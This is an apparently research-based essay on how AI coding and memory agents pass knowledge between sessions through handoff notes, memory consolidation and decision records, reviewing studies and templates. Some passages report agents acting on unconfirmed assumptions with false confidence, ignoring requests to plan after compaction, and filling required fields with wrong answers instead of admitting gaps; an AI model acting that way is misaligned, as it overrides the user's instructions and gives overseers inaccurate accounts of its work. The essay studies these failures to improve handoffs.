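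*Intent Mismatch* disputes that an early assumption is simply a mistake. The simulated users in the experiment didn't correct the model when it guessed wrong, but real users often would. The paper also reports that rewriting the user's input to clarify their intent recovered much of the lost performance.

This is a fair criticism of the 30% figure as a guide to ordinary chats. But people who hand long tasks to an agent can be passive too. On the booking site, the teacher never answered the model's remark about time zones. She is even less likely to correct a later session, because she can't see that her silence has been treated as a design decision.

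Failing to ask a question does more harm in a long task, and researchers have begun to test for it. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from the instructions for long tasks, then checks whether agents begin critical actions before asking for what they need. It also checks for "false confidence", which means stating or acting on an assumption without seeking confirmation. The booking model's behaviour in session one would arguably count as false confidence, since it announced an assumption and went ahead. The problem is harder to detect in session two because the note no longer shows that any information is missing.

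The blog post *The most hated part of Claude Code is compaction. But why?* reports that agents make unverified assumptions about earlier work after compaction. It cites a Reddit user who found that the model ignored requests to plan after compaction and went straight to coding. This evidence is anecdotal, but it matches the pattern in Laban and colleagues' experiments.

These studies tested models after training had finished, so they show that the habit exists but not where it came from. Training is one possible cause. Companies adjust chat models partly according to how people or other models rate their replies, and a complete answer might well get a better rating than a question. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare versions of the same model that differed only in this part of their training.

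### Standing by an earlier answer

People often become more attached to a choice once they've made it, and models may do the same. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) made use of the fact that researchers can measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first judgement, which is impossible with a person.

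One study found a "choice-supportive bias" in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Choosing an answer made the models more confident in it, and they were reluctant to change it. They also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

On the booking site, these two tendencies could lead the model to keep local time for months while nobody objects, then abandon it as soon as the teacher questions it, even if she has misunderstood how the times work. In both cases, the model would be acting without weighing the reasons for the choice.

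However, a handoff note doesn't always present an earlier choice as the model's own. Codex's preamble attributes the work to another language model, which should weaken the bias if the bias depends on a sense of authorship. A progress file with the line "I decided to use local time" might strengthen it.

In a related test, Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong fact as a memory, a document or an earlier message. All four models followed it least often when it appeared as an earlier message. The smallest model followed the earlier message in 22% of cases, the memory in 31% and the document in 62%. This suggests that being part of the conversation isn't enough to give a claim extra weight. The test didn't compare a model's own words with someone else's, so it doesn't settle whether authorship matters.

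Models also have trouble finding their own mistakes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews research in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but could often fix an error once they knew where it was. When a note lists local time among a dozen other decisions, the model in the next session can't tell from the note which of them to recheck.

### Copying earlier work

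Some agents store records of past tasks and use them as examples for new ones. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three such agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned driving routes, and one identified attacks on networked devices. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the researchers call *experience-following*.

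This works well if the stored output is right. They compared four policies for deciding what to store:

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed starting set only | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every completed task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks whose output matched the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

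Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and the difference was clear for the first two agents. More experience helped only when somebody had checked it. The last row shows what a very reliable check could achieve, but few real projects have a list of right answers to compare with.

To test whether errors in the stored work were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its earlier outputs with correct ones. Performance improved straight away. When the agent stored every task, the gap between the two versions widened over time because the uncorrected version copied mistakes from its memory and stored the results as new examples.

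The agents received these records as demonstrations of how to do a task and were meant to follow them, so this study is weak evidence of deference. It's better evidence that a model doesn't reliably detect when an example is wrong, even one from its own earlier work.

A handoff note usually contains conclusions instead of complete examples, and conclusions may be riskier to keep. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared kinds of memory on three benchmarks with three models each. On average across the nine combinations, agents that kept only the records of past tasks succeeded in about 53% of new tasks. Agents that kept only the rules they had inferred from those records succeeded in 49%, as did agents that kept both. The best method, which averaged 60%, kept the records, wrote new guidance from them when a task needed it, and then discarded that guidance.

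They note that a rule may depend on conditions that don't hold in a later task. "Store times as local time" is one such rule. But the rules may also have done worse simply because an agent can retrieve only a limited amount of memory at once, and rules take up space that records could have filled. An agent with no stored memory succeeded in about 41% of tasks, and any stored memory did better than that on average.

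### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models do better on some of these tests, but they also fail in different ways. On STALE, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised outdated facts far better than the other models, yet it still accepted the premise of most loaded questions. GPT-5.4 scored only about half as high as Qwen3.5-27B, so overall ability doesn't reliably predict performance.

In Hu and Ramachandran's tests, larger models were better at ignoring a plain outdated note but more likely to follow one with a later date. The larger models also read dates more accurately, which may be why, since a misleading date can only mislead a model that understands it. Hu and Ramachandran contrast this with a study by De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, in which larger models were harder to sway when a user openly told them they were wrong. Even the largest model in Hu and Ramachandran's main series was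 tiny compared with those behind commercial coding agents, so the pattern may not continue at that scale.

Tests of extra reasoning time showed no benefit, but they covered only scenarios where the model had no other source of information. More thinking can't reveal that a fact has changed if nothing in the prompt shows it.

How the memory presents a change may matter as much as the strength of the model. Chao and colleagues built a prototype called CUPMEM, which checks whether each old entry still holds when new information arrives and labels it accordingly. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68%, higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro scored by reading the whole history. Most of that lead came from the loaded questions, where CUPMEM scored 78% and 75%. It did worse than Gemini on open requests, with 32% and 43%, so the model's advice didn't always reflect even a clearly labelled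 change.

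## What happens when each summary is written from the last one

A session that receives a summary usually writes its own, based partly on the one it received, so by the tenth session a remark from the first may have passed through nine summaries. In the study by Salle and colleagues, rules went missing over successive compactions, but the figures don't isolate the effect of repetition.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, by Yibo Liu, separates what a note's writer left out from what the writer never worked out. The two are hard to tell apart in a real project, so Liu built small artificial worlds whose rules are known in full and fit into a short note.

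### The worlds

Each of the 56 worlds is a text program with hidden rules. In one *life*, the agent reads a screen, replies with up to five actions and sees the result. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. Nobody tells the agent what the goal is. A row of five marks shows its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches, from 0 to 5.

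One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match and the agent has made one further move first. If the agent doesn't complete the operation within three moves, the life ends. The agent sees only lamps changing and lives ending, and has to work out which of its actions caused each result.

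The starting position changes with each life, so only the rules are worth passing on. For every world, Liu wrote a note that states all the rules in 300 characters or fewer. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with this note and 0.6% without it. Liu included only worlds where the note made a large difference, so that a low score would reflect missing knowledge.

### Four ways of passing on the past

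Liu compared four sequences of eight lives:

| Condition | Who plays | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One agent | Its whole history | There is no note |
| Record relay | A new agent each life | The full record of earlier lives | There is no note |
| Compaction relay | A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The previous note and the record of every life so far |
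| Relay | A new agent each life | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life |

Ordinary compaction is most like the relay, because each summary builds on the one before. The records contain the screens and actions but not the agents' reasoning.

Each condition differs from the next in one respect, which lets Liu split up the *handoff loss*, meaning how much worse the relay does than a single agent with its whole history. If M, F, C and R are the average scores in lives five to eight for memory, record relay, compaction relay and relay, then:

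M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most, M was 4.24, F was 4.29, C was 3.47 and R was 1.65. The total loss of 2.59 marks is therefore the sum of −0.05 from changing the agent (M − F), 0.82 from compressing once (F − C) and 1.82 from compressing repeatedly (C − R).

### Where the loss comes from

All six models did worse in the relay. The "share lost" below is the handoff loss divided by the gain an agent with its whole history has over one playing a single life with no information.

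| Model | Relay score | Memory score | Share lost | Memory life that matches the eighth relay life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% | 3.0 |

For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. The chains improved more slowly than the single agents, but their scores were still rising at the end.

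Changing the agent did not measurably hurt performance. On each model's ten worst worlds, new agents with the full record did about as well as the original agent, and GPT-6 Astra's did slightly better. Repeated compression accounted for 70% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss on these worlds and 82% of GPT-6 Astra's, and writing each note from the full record eliminated that part of the loss. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, it eliminated only 40% of the loss, and a single compression caused about as much loss as the repetition did.

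These percentages may be a little too high. Liu chose the ten worlds because the relay had done especially badly on them, and some of those bad results will have been due to chance, so almost any other condition would have looked better by comparison. Across all 56 worlds, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%.

The loss was also larger on worlds that took longer to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks on worlds that a single agent with its whole history solved within two lives, but 1.01 marks on worlds that agent solved in its fifth life or later, or never solved. If an agent can work out the rules in one life, it only has to state them in its note.

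### What happened to wrong statements

Liu had a model read each note and answer multiple-choice questions about the world's rules, with "the note does not say" as one of the options. Each fact therefore counted as right, wrong or absent, and Liu could follow it from one note to the next:

| Fact in one note | What happened in the next note | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Still right | 89% | 87% |
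| Wrong | Repeated | 60% | 49% |
| Wrong | Corrected | 16% | 20% |
| Absent | Appeared | 14% | 15% |

Wrong statements were therefore much more likely to be repeated than corrected. The remaining 24% and 31% presumably dropped out of the notes. Dropping an error stops it from spreading for the moment, but leaves no record that anyone doubted it, so a later agent could make the same guess again.

If GPT-6.1 Sol repeats 60% of its wrong statements from one note to the next, and each step is independent, about 22% would remain after three further notes (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The figure for GPT-6 Astra would be about 12%. The steps probably aren't independent, though, because a wrong rule that has survived one life may well be one that ordinary play doesn't test, which would make it more likely to survive the next.

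Overall, 6% of the facts on Liu's list were wrong in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes, and 4% were wrong in GPT-6 Astra's. A second reader model labelled every claim in the notes, including those not on the list. On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost the most, 18% of its claims were false and 16% were true general rules. Nearly all the rest described events in a single life. On ten worlds with no loss, 8% of claims were false and 44% were true general rules.

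An agent that acts on a wrong rule in one of Liu's worlds will often lose a life, which gives it some reason to doubt the rule. Wrong assumptions about a booking site might come to light less often. For example, the assumption that all the teacher's customers share a time zone causes no trouble until somebody books from a different one.

### Why a ledger didn't help

One might expect better notes if the writer had to separate what it knew from what it was guessing. Liu tested several such requests with GPT-6.1 Sol on its ten worst worlds. One called for a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. These are the average marks of the later agents, by the length limit of the note:

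| Request to the writer | 300 characters | 600 characters | 1,500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 |
| Revise the inherited note | 1.98 | – | – |
| Keep a ledger | 1.57 | 1.95 | – |
| Mark what was verified and record unexplained observations | – | – | 3.49 |
| Plain request, with access to the full record | 3.47 | – | 3.47 |

The ledger did no better than the plain request at either length. It did slightly worse at 300 characters, perhaps because its headings used up scarce space, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm. Longer notes helped a great deal, up to 1,500 characters. But when the writer had the full record, it did nearly as well in 300 characters as it did in 1,500 without it.

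Writers leave out observations they don't know are important, and Liu thinks this is why a different request didn't help. A ledger has a heading for open questions, but the writer can only list what they recognise as a question. A longer note has room for some raw observations alongside the conclusions, so a later agent may be able to use details the writer didn't understand.

This suggests that a ledger could have listed the booking site's single time zone as an open question only if the model had identified it as an assumption. If the model had never considered time zones, the ledger would have contained nothing about them.

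The result therefore doesn't show that ledgers fail when the writer already knows about the doubts. Liu measured how far later agents got, not whether they treated uncertain statements more cautiously.

Liu recommends storing the full record separately, so that the writer of each new summary can consult it. This is easy with eight short lives, but after a few compactions in a real project, the whole record may not fit in a single call. The summariser would then have to search the record or read it in parts, which the experiment didn't test. Even with full access, GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes stated only 47% of the facts correctly, compared with 24% in the ordinary relay. These figures come from the worlds graded so far, most of which are hard ones.

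The study has other limits. Liu is its only author and hasn't released the code, so nobody else can easily rerun it. The models come from only two providers. Liu doesn't claim that losses of this size would occur in software engineering, where the knowledge at risk is also different. The agents in the study had to discover rules, but the booking model had made its decision itself and could have put both the decision and the reason in its note.

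### Drift towards what the learners expect

Liu connects these results to the theory of *iterated learning*, which concerns chains where each learner learns from something the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. Their learners are idealised:

1. Every learner starts with the same *prior*, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any evidence.
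2. The learner sees data d from the previous learner and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).
3. It picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the updated probabilities.
4. It uses that hypothesis to produce new data for the next learner, who sees nothing else.

After enough steps, the chance that a learner holds a particular hypothesis equals its prior probability, whatever the first learner saw. This happens because every learner applies the prior, but only the first sees the original evidence.

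Suppose that every session starts with 80% confidence that a small business has customers in only one time zone, and that the first session establishes that this teacher's customers are in several. Each session's note gives only an indirect clue to its conclusion, and the clue is right 90% of the time. With these invented numbers, the chance that a session concludes the customers are in several time zones is 63% after one handoff, 43% after two and 32% after three. It then settles towards 20%, the same as with no note.

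The speed of this drift depends on how reliably each step passes on the belief. If every note stated the fact outright and every session copied it, there would be no drift. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about points that a note only implies.

Griffiths and Kalish show that if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random, the outcome depends on the reliability of the data as well as the prior. If the clues in the example were right only 75% of the time, a session that read a clue pointing to several time zones would still assign a probability of 57% to one time zone and 43% to several. It would settle on one time zone, so the correct answer would be lost at the first handoff.

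Some evidence suggests that real learners behave roughly this way. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each person learned how two quantities were related from the previous person's answers. Within one to four generations, the chains usually settled on a straight line sloping upwards, whatever the first person had seen. The paper also cites work that found similar dynamics in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule. This matters because neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out.

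### When the chain also gets new evidence

The drift described by Griffiths and Kalish occurs when learners see only their predecessor's output. Liu's agents had more to learn from because each played a life of its own, and a real session can read files and ask the user questions. According to *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014), chains with outside evidence don't have to drift back to the prior, but their success depends heavily on what the learners pass on.

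In *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, Beppu and Griffiths (2009) compared two extremes of what each learner in a chain passes to the next. When learners passed on only examples, which the next learner couldn't tell apart from real observations, those at the end of the chain did no better than somebody working alone. When they passed on how plausible they found each hypothesis, which is mathematically equivalent to passing on all the evidence so far, the chain eventually reached the right answer.

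Whalen and colleagues tested a case in between, where each person passed on only a conclusion, as the booking site's note did. They recruited 927 people online to sort eight blocks into two categories. Each participant saw a machine test some of the blocks, with occasional errors, and saw how the previous participant had sorted all eight. Accuracy generally improved over the first few generations and then levelled off. In most conditions, it levelled off before people had fully learned the categories.

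These results seem to favour a ledger, since it records more than the conclusion. But the theory's learners assign a probability to every possible hypothesis, while a ledger covers only those its writer has considered. This may be why Liu's ledger was no substitute for the record.

*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) shows that the learners also need observations that add to what they already know. Building the reminders and the missed-lesson fee revealed nothing about where the teacher's customers lived. Better notes could have preserved the doubt about time zones through those sessions, but resolving it would have required new information.

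### Memories that get worse with rewriting

Liu's chains kept improving, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that repeated rewriting can make an agent do worse than it would with no memory. They studied agents that turn records of past tasks into general written lessons and revise those lessons as new tasks arrive, a process called *consolidation*.

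In their most striking test, they took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it could solve only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. (The paper's abstract describes the model as failing on 54% of the puzzles, but in the main text this is roughly the share it still solved.)

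The difference between batched updates and updates after each puzzle was smaller when Zhang and colleagues repeated the test ten times. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with batched updates and 55.8% with updates after each puzzle, which means that much of the drop from 100% occurred with both methods. They had also picked the puzzles because the model could solve them, so the 100% starting point overstates its usual accuracy. A wider set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer comparison. Accuracy on that set averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten.

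Stronger agents with full control over their memory also tended to improve and then decline. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and had fallen to 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% and then down to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and finished at 48%, which was still better than its 40% without memory.

Zhang and colleagues then restricted how GPT-5.4 could update its lessons after each new example. Without any memory, the model scored 38.6% on these puzzles.

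| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

The researchers call rewriting the most damaging step. But banning rewriting, so that the model could only add lessons, raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, while also hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20. This suggests that inherited conclusions were influencing how the model interpreted new evidence, even when it had the correct solutions in front of it. The benefit of hiding them disappeared when the model updated its lessons after every eight examples, so it may apply only to frequent, small updates.

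The resulting lessons were often distorted as well as incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found rules that had lost their exceptions and conditions, and procedures that were stated confidently but had never been correct. In a simulated science laboratory, one lesson was to use a lighter, a fire or an oven to change a substance's state, although some of the tasks required cooling.

In another run in the same laboratory, the wording of the lessons also became firmer. After the first round of consolidation, all 16 lessons described something that "may be necessary". After the twentieth, three of the 17 used "should", including one about building circuits that had originally used "may". The agent's average test score had fallen from 7.45 to −8.66, so added experience doesn't seem to have justified the stronger wording.

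## How to record assumptions, open questions and uncertainty

The booking site's first handoff note recorded the choice of local time and nothing else about it. To decide whether to reopen a choice, a later reader needs to know how firm it was, what evidence supported it, who approved it, which alternative lost, what would change it and what now depends on it. A fuller note, written at the end of session one, might look like this:

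| What the note records | Booking site, end of session one |
|---|---|
| Decision | The site stores lesson times as local time, with no time zone. |
| Status | Provisional. |
| Evidence | None. This works only if all the customers share a time zone, and nobody has checked. |
| Approval | The model chose this. The teacher hasn't confirmed it. |
| Rejected alternative | UTC, plus each customer's time zone. |
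| What would change it | Any customer outside the teacher's time zone. |
| What depends on it | Nothing yet. Ask the teacher before building anything that uses lesson times. |

The right-hand column has 63 words, compared with six in the original line. Copying the model's 30-word remark from session one would have been shorter. The remark contains the decision, the words "for now", the assumption, the alternative and the condition for switching. It leaves out only the list of dependent features and the fact that the teacher did not respond.

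That list needs the most upkeep. After session three it should include the reminders and the missed-lesson fee, but it will only do so if it is updated in every session that adds a feature.

Recording 50 decisions this way would take over 3,000 words, more than many summaries have room for. Marking everything as doubtful would also make the marks useless. When Kwon used a strongly worded warning, the models escalated every request even though the memory was correct. It makes sense to reserve the full form for unconfirmed choices that would be hard to reverse.

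No published experiment seems to have tested this exact form, but earlier results are relevant to parts of it. Kwon found that some models ignored an "unverified" tag beside a claim stated as fact, so the word "Provisional" may do little by itself. The last row includes an instruction because Sun and colleagues found that executors stopped when a note marked a missing approval as a reason to stop. Like Liu's unsuccessful ledger, the form can hold only the assumptions its writer has noticed.

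### Templates in use

Several practitioners and tool developers have published templates for handoff notes. They offer experience and advice, but none reports a controlled comparison between a template and an ordinary summary.

Moltchat Agent Commons' *Handoff notes between agent sessions* (2026) separates verified facts from unresolved points. In its example, an agent has to find the 2022 poverty rate for El Paso County, Texas, to two decimal places. The note lists 18.9 under "Verified", with its source and the date the agent fetched it. The "Unresolved" entry is that the source publishes only one decimal place, so the next action is to fetch the underlying counts and divide them.

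This works well for facts, but the template has no field for decisions. On the booking site, "times are stored as local time" could go under "Verified", and the assumption about the customers would appear under "Unresolved" only if the model listed it separately.

*The handoff note* (2026) contains a prompt for people to paste into a session they are about to leave. The prompt specifies a note of under 200 words covering the goal, the next step, anything that has changed, anything off-limits, the one source or fact that matters most, and "what's settled and should not be reopened". The last item is reasonable, since nobody wants to argue through every finished decision again in a new tool. But the prompt has no field for choices that are still open, so a model might well list a tentative choice, such as local time, as settled. The next session would then start with an instruction not to reopen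 it.

The template's main safeguard is that the user reads the note before passing it on. *The handoff note* warns that a confident record of an outdated fact is worse than no note, but its advice on decisions is to look for any that the model has made sound less firm than they were. The user should also look for tentative decisions that the model has recorded as settled. These would be easier to find if the prompt had one more line, such as "Provisional: choices nobody has confirmed, and what they assume".

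The most detailed of these templates is gzkit's */gz-session-handoff*, a command for writing and loading handoff notes in software projects. It requires seven sections, including decisions with their reasons and rejected alternatives, "Pending Work / Open Loops", and a list of checks for the next agent to run.

| | Moltchat Agent Commons | *The handoff note* | gzkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | No field | Yes | Yes |
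| Status | Facts are verified or unresolved | Settled decisions only | Separate section for open items |
| Evidence | Source and date for each fact | The most important source or fact | Rationale, files and checks |
| Approval | No field | No field | No field |
| Rejected alternative | No field | No field | Yes |
| What would change it | No field | No field | No field |
| What depends on it | No field | No field | "Non-obvious dependencies" |

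None of the three has a field for who approved a decision, so it's hard in the receiving session to distinguish the teacher's instructions from the model's own choices. A careful writer could still name the approver in the rationale.

### Whether banning "TBD" hides gaps

gzkit checks each note automatically before accepting it. File paths must exist, and the note can't contain passwords or similar secrets, or placeholders such as "TBD" and "TODO". The ban on placeholders presumably stops a model from leaving a required section unfinished. But "TBD" can also be an honest answer. If the model writes "Customers' time zones: TBD", the note fails.

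The model could then write "The teacher hasn't confirmed her customers' time zones. Ask her before building billing." This is better than "TBD" and belongs in the section on open loops. But the model could also guess and write "Customers are in Madrid". A check for placeholders would accept either.

Nobody seems to have measured how models usually fill in a required field when the answer is still unknown. Kwon's arithmetic tests give some reason for concern, because models that had declined to answer usually entered the old, wrong total when a required field left them no way to decline. A safer check would reject "TBD" but accept a statement of what is unknown and who could settle it, and the error message could suggest that wording.

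gzkit also classifies notes by age. An agent can resume directly from a note less than 24 hours old, while a note older than 72 hours requires human verification. Age is a reasonable sign that facts may have changed, but it says nothing about whether anyone checked them in the first place. The guess about the teacher's customers was just as unsupported an hour after the model made it.

### Recording what turned out to be wrong

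*The Handoff Document* (Crosley, 2026) describes a handoff note that includes a record of the errors in its earlier drafts and the ideas that were rejected. Crosley spent two sessions with an AI agent investigating why one page of a website took 14.3 seconds to load. Reviews found that the first draft of the note blamed the wrong part of the code, the second proposed changes that wouldn't have helped, and the third overlooked a reason why its fix for the weather data would still delay the page.

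Four days later, another session worked from the 103-line note, and the load time fell to 108 milliseconds. Crosley argues that without the note, the new session would have repeated the same mistakes. That is plausible, but nobody ran a session without the note for comparison.

Crosley also treats a long revision history as a sign that a diagnosis has survived challenge, but it could equally mean that the first draft was poor. The reasons for each revision are more useful than the number of revisions, because a later reader can check whether those reasons still apply.

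### Architecture decision records

Software teams had this problem long before they used language models. Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011) describes a developer who joins a project and finds a puzzling choice with no explanation. The developer can either accept or reverse the choice without understanding it. If a team accepts too many decisions this way, it becomes afraid to change anything.

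Nygard's remedy is the *architecture decision record*, a text file of one or two pages that covers a single important decision. It has five parts:

- The title names the decision.
- The context describes the circumstances and competing pressures.
- The decision states what the team will do.
- The status is "proposed" until the people involved agree, and "accepted" afterwards. If a later record changes or reverses the decision, the status becomes "deprecated" or "superseded", with a link to the replacement.
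- The consequences cover the results of the decision, including the bad ones.

For the booking site, record 1 would be "The site stores local time", with the status "proposed". If the teacher then mentioned a student in Lisbon, the model would write record 2, choosing UTC, and mark record 1 as superseded. In a later session, the model could read both the current design and the reason for the change.

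*Architecture Decision Record*, on Martin Fowler's website, recommends that a team never reopen or change an accepted record. A team that changes its mind writes a new record, so that the old one remains as history. The instruction in *The handoff note* sounds similar but has a different purpose.

The format has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, its status field records whether someone agreed to a decision, not whether there is evidence for it. The teacher might approve local time without thinking about where her students live, and the status would change to "accepted" with the assumption still unchecked. Second, Cognitect describes the context section as simply stating facts. A model that follows this literally might write the assumption "All customers are in one time zone" there as a fact. A separate line for assumptions would avoid this.

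The original evidence for decision records is thin. Nygard's team had used them on a few projects for about three months. The six to ten developers who had worked on those projects all appreciated the context, but the team didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions.

### Tracing what rests on an assumption

A decision record describes the consequences the team expects when writing it. To find everything that has since come to depend on an assumption, somebody has to record those dependencies as they arise. In *An Assumption-based TMS*, de Kleer (1986) worked out a systematic way to do this. A *truth maintenance system* (TMS) is a program that keeps track of conclusions and the reasons for them while another program does the reasoning.

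Earlier systems of this kind marked each statement as believed or not believed. A typical handoff note is similar, since it presents one set of beliefs and omits the rest. In de Kleer's system, each statement instead has a *label*, which lists the sets of assumptions that would each be enough to support it. If C is the set of assumptions currently in force, the rule is:

statement d holds under C if some set E in the label of d satisfies E ⊆ C

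This means C contains every assumption in at least one of the sets. When the program finds that some assumptions contradict one another or the known facts, it records them as a *nogood* set. It then removes from every label any set that contains the nogood.

The booking site needs four assumptions:

- L: the site stores local time.
- U: the site stores UTC and each customer's time zone.
- Z: all the customers share a time zone.
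- G: a customer who hasn't joined after 15 minutes isn't coming.

When a customer from Lisbon books a lesson, Z becomes a nogood by itself, and the labels change as follows:

| Statement | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|
| The stored time shows when the lesson starts | {L, Z} or {U} | {U} |
| Reminders go out 24 hours before the lesson | {L, Z} or {U} | {U} |
| Only customers who miss a lesson pay the fee | {L, Z, G} or {U, G} | {U, G} |
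| The calendar uses the teacher's colours | No assumptions needed | No assumptions needed |

Under the site's current design, L applies and U doesn't, so the first three statements are no longer true. The model can use the labels to identify what needs fixing, which doesn't include the calendar. The labels also show that switching to UTC would make all three true again, although the fee would still depend on G.

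De Kleer developed the method for programs that search through many possible solutions. One application was finding faults in electronic circuits, where the program assumes that each component works and predicts the circuit's behaviour. When a measurement contradicts a prediction, that prediction's label shows which components could be at fault.

In such programs, the reasoning component supplies a justification for every conclusion. A coding model usually doesn't, so when it writes the reminders, somebody would have to record that they rely on Z. The method also can't recover information that the site never stored, such as the time zone each customer meant when booking.

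Labels can also grow very large. DeCoste (1991) calls this a "label explosion" and proposes compressing them. Ten independent choices with two options each allow 1,024 combinations. Most projects need to track far fewer, because they have one current design and a short list of doubtful assumptions. In a simple version, the writer would number each assumption and add that number wherever something relies on it, such as "Reminders (relies on A1)". If A1 turned out to be false, a text search would find the affected features. This would add a few words per feature, and no published study seems to have tested it in handoff notes.

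### Keeping the original events

Another approach is to keep the full record and generate the notes from it. In *event sourcing*, software adds each event to a permanent log and keeps any summary of the current state in a separate file, which it can rebuild from the log. *ESAA-Conversational* applies this to handoffs between coding agents. Ordinary code, not a language model, copies the visible conversation into the log and generates the handoff and decision files from it.

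References from the decision file to the original messages prevent one kind of drift, because a later session that doubts an entry can check those messages instead of relying on a summary of a summary. However, the message log leaves out hidden reasoning and raw tool output. If the model tested something and didn't describe the result in its visible reply, the log won't include that result.

The system also has no event for changing or withdrawing a decision, though it has events for creating, updating and closing tasks. If the model recorded "use local time" and later "use UTC", the file would presumably list both. A status field like Nygard's would let the model mark the first as superseded.

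The evidence for the system is a case study of its own development, with 570 events in one workspace. Of these, 562 were conversation turns, so the agents recorded at most eight decisions and task changes. The study shows that several agents can work from one log, but it doesn't compare their work with work done from an ordinary handoff.

*ChronoMem* (2026) also uses a permanent log, and it lets a user ask in ordinary language to undo something. The system then restores the whole memory to an earlier version. This is simpler than tracking assumptions but much less precise. Restoring the version from the end of session one would remove the reminders and billing from the booking model's memory, along with any useful information added since, such as the teacher's prices.

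### Storing rival conclusions

Memory stores raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because each entry usually contains a single conclusion. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose requests to an online service keep timing out. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service and never finds out that it was only busy.

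Their system, BeliefMem, stores several possible conclusions, each with its own probability. When new evidence supports a conclusion, its probability p rises to:

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

Here Δ is the strength of the new evidence, which a language model scores from 0 to 1. When the agent looks something up, it gets the rival conclusions with their probabilities.

The researchers tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For comparison, they tested versions of BeliefMem with parts removed and the existing product mem0. LoCoMo scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the answers match the expected words. The ALFWorld results for BeliefMem come from its best setting, which used half the available training records.

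| Memory | LoCoMo score (GPT-4o-mini) | ALFWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMem | 42.4 | 59.9% |
| All conclusions, probabilities hidden | 28.5 | 51.8% |
| Most likely conclusion only | 22.6 | 28.7% |
| Mem0 | 35.2 | 39.8% |

On ALFWorld, about three quarters of BeliefMem's gain over its single-conclusion version came from keeping the alternatives. On LoCoMo, most of the gain came from also showing the probabilities. Both results support recording the rejected alternative, though the comparison may be unfair. The single-conclusion version did worse than mem0, which also stores single conclusions, so removing the alternatives may have damaged it in other ways. BeliefMem's lead over other systems is also fairly small, given that the best rival on ALFWorld completed 54% of tasks and mem0's developers report a LoCoMo score of 41.0.

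*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) compares two versions of an agent. One kept track of everything it had observed. The other had the same information plus a record of where unseen objects might be, and it consistently did better on ALFWorld and in a simulated science laboratory. This suggests that a list of open possibilities is useful even when the record of past observations is complete.

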